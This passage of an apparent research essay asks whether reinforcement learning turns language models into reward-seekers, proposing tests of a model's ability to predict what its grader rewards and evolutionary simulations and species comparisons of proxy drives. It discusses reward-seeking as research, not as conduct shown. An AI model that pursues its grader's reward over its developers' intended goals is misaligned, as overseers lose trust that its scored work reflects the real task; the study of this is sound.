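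A short experiment may also exaggerate the importance of the starting point. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that heavy reinforcement learning, which can use as much computing power as the initial training on text, can change a model's character in ways that are hard to predict. A company's longer training run might therefore override a starting point that decided the outcome in a short experiment.

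Finally, a small model may be unable to form an accurate idea of its grader. If so, its failure to become a reward-seeker would be weak evidence about larger models. In an appendix to *Without specific countermeasures*, Cotra described evidence that would change her mind about how models generalize, and included a useful safeguard. Researchers would first show that a model has some ability, such as recognizing red objects. They would then describe training that seems to reward using that ability, such as going to red objects, and correctly predict that the model will do something else.

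In this case, the ability is working out what a grader will reward. Before training, researchers should test this by giving the model scoring scripts and reviewers' emails and asking which option would score highest. A model's failure to become a reward-seeker is evidence against the hypothesis only if the model passed this test. vigji has published the code, documents and results of the attempted replication on Olmo 3, so other researchers could build on that work to add such a test.

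### Testing the evolutionary half

Computer simulations can separately vary two factors that are never separated in nature, the stability of the environment and animals' ability to perceive their own fitness. Suppose simulated animals inherit built-in rewards for several cues, such as sweetness and warmth, and mutations change the strength of each reward. In half of the simulated worlds, the animals also have an internal sense of how much a recent action raised or lowered their expected inclusive fitness. The program can calculate this by replaying the same moment many times with different actions. Mutations can attach reward to this sense just as they can to sweetness.

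Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, provides a possible starting point, with simulations of agents whose rewards change as their environment does. The main comparison would be between two explanations for the persistence of proxies:

| Simulated world | If stability preserves proxies | If the lack of a fitness signal preserves them |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, no fitness signal | Fixed proxies | Fixed proxies |
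| Unstable, no fitness signal | Fixed proxies weaken | Animals still rely on proxies, perhaps different ones |
| Stable, fitness signal | Fixed proxies | Pursuit of the fitness signal |
| Unstable, fitness signal | Pursuit of the fitness signal | Pursuit of the fitness signal |

The stable world with a fitness signal is the most informative. If animals there abandon sweetness for the signal, stability alone was not enough to preserve the proxy. But if sweetness works almost perfectly, neither motive has much advantage over the other, and whichever came first might persist. Half the populations should therefore begin with a strong taste for sweetness and half with a strong interest in the fitness signal.

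Real animals can't receive such a signal, but biologists can compare pairs of closely related species with different histories, such as aquatic insects that use polarized light to find water. In each pair, one species would come from a region where such light has long led to lasting water, and the other from a region where it often led to pools that dried out. The biologists would raise both species from eggs in the same laboratory, so that differences in experience couldn't explain the result, and offer them a shiny dry surface. If stability preserves proxies, the species from the region where the light was more reliable should be more strongly attracted to the surface.

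The two species in one pair could differ for many reasons, so the comparison needs pairs from many separate branches of the family tree. The paired species should also be about equally good at judging water by other means, because better information can weaken a proxy too, as in the model by Rayo and Robson.

For some drives, biologists can alter the cue. Soubki and colleagues describe a 1982 experiment by Malte Andersson on long-tailed widowbirds, whose males grow tail feathers about half a meter long. Andersson trimmed the tails of some males and glued the feathers onto others. Males with lengthened tails mated more successfully, although those with shortened tails held their territories for just as long. The females were responding to tail length, whatever the male's other qualities. Biologists could run similar experiments on related species and compare the strength of this preference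 with how reliably a long tail has indicated a good mate in each species.

Two results together would most clearly refute claim 1, that proxy drives lasted because their environments were stable. Across many pairs of species, a cue's past reliability would make no difference to the strength of the drive, and in simulations, the fitness signal would replace proxies just as quickly in stable worlds as in unstable ones. The simulations are needed because insects might show no difference only because they lacked the genetic variation to lose the drive. If insects from regions where the cue was unreliable were less attracted to shiny surfaces, that would support the claim, but it wouldn't show that they had begun to pursue fitness instead.

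### Why evolution can't decide the AI case

If the simulations showed that unstable worlds reliably produce animals that pursue their fitness signal, the result would be more relevant to agents that receive their reward as an input than to language models. The simulated animals could perceive the true target, but a language model usually has to infer what its grader will reward. If no such animals ever appeared, the cause might be that evolution must build every concept from nothing, whereas reinforcement learning on a language model starts with concepts the model already has.

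The environment also varies differently in the two processes. An ancestral climate might change for everyone at once and stay changed for a thousand generations, so a lineage that relied on a failing proxy could die out before the old conditions returned. Training usually mixes many tasks together. A model that does badly on one kind of task loses some reward, but it soon returns to tasks where its old proxy works, and it can often tell from the prompt which kind of task it faces. A model can therefore keep a gated bundle of proxies more easily than an animal that can't tell when its world has changed.

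Evolution also has no counterpart to the goal that developers intend a model to have. An animal can pursue a proxy or, in principle, fitness, but no developer meant it to pursue something else. So experiments on insects or simulated foragers can't show whether a language model will seek reward or do what its developers want.

Drawing conclusions about evolution from reinforcement learning is no safer. If the 120 training runs produced reward-seekers only in varied environments, that would show that variety can turn a system that already understands grading into a reward-seeker. It wouldn't explain why people like sugar, since no human ancestor began with an understanding of inclusive fitness that a less stable world could have strengthened.
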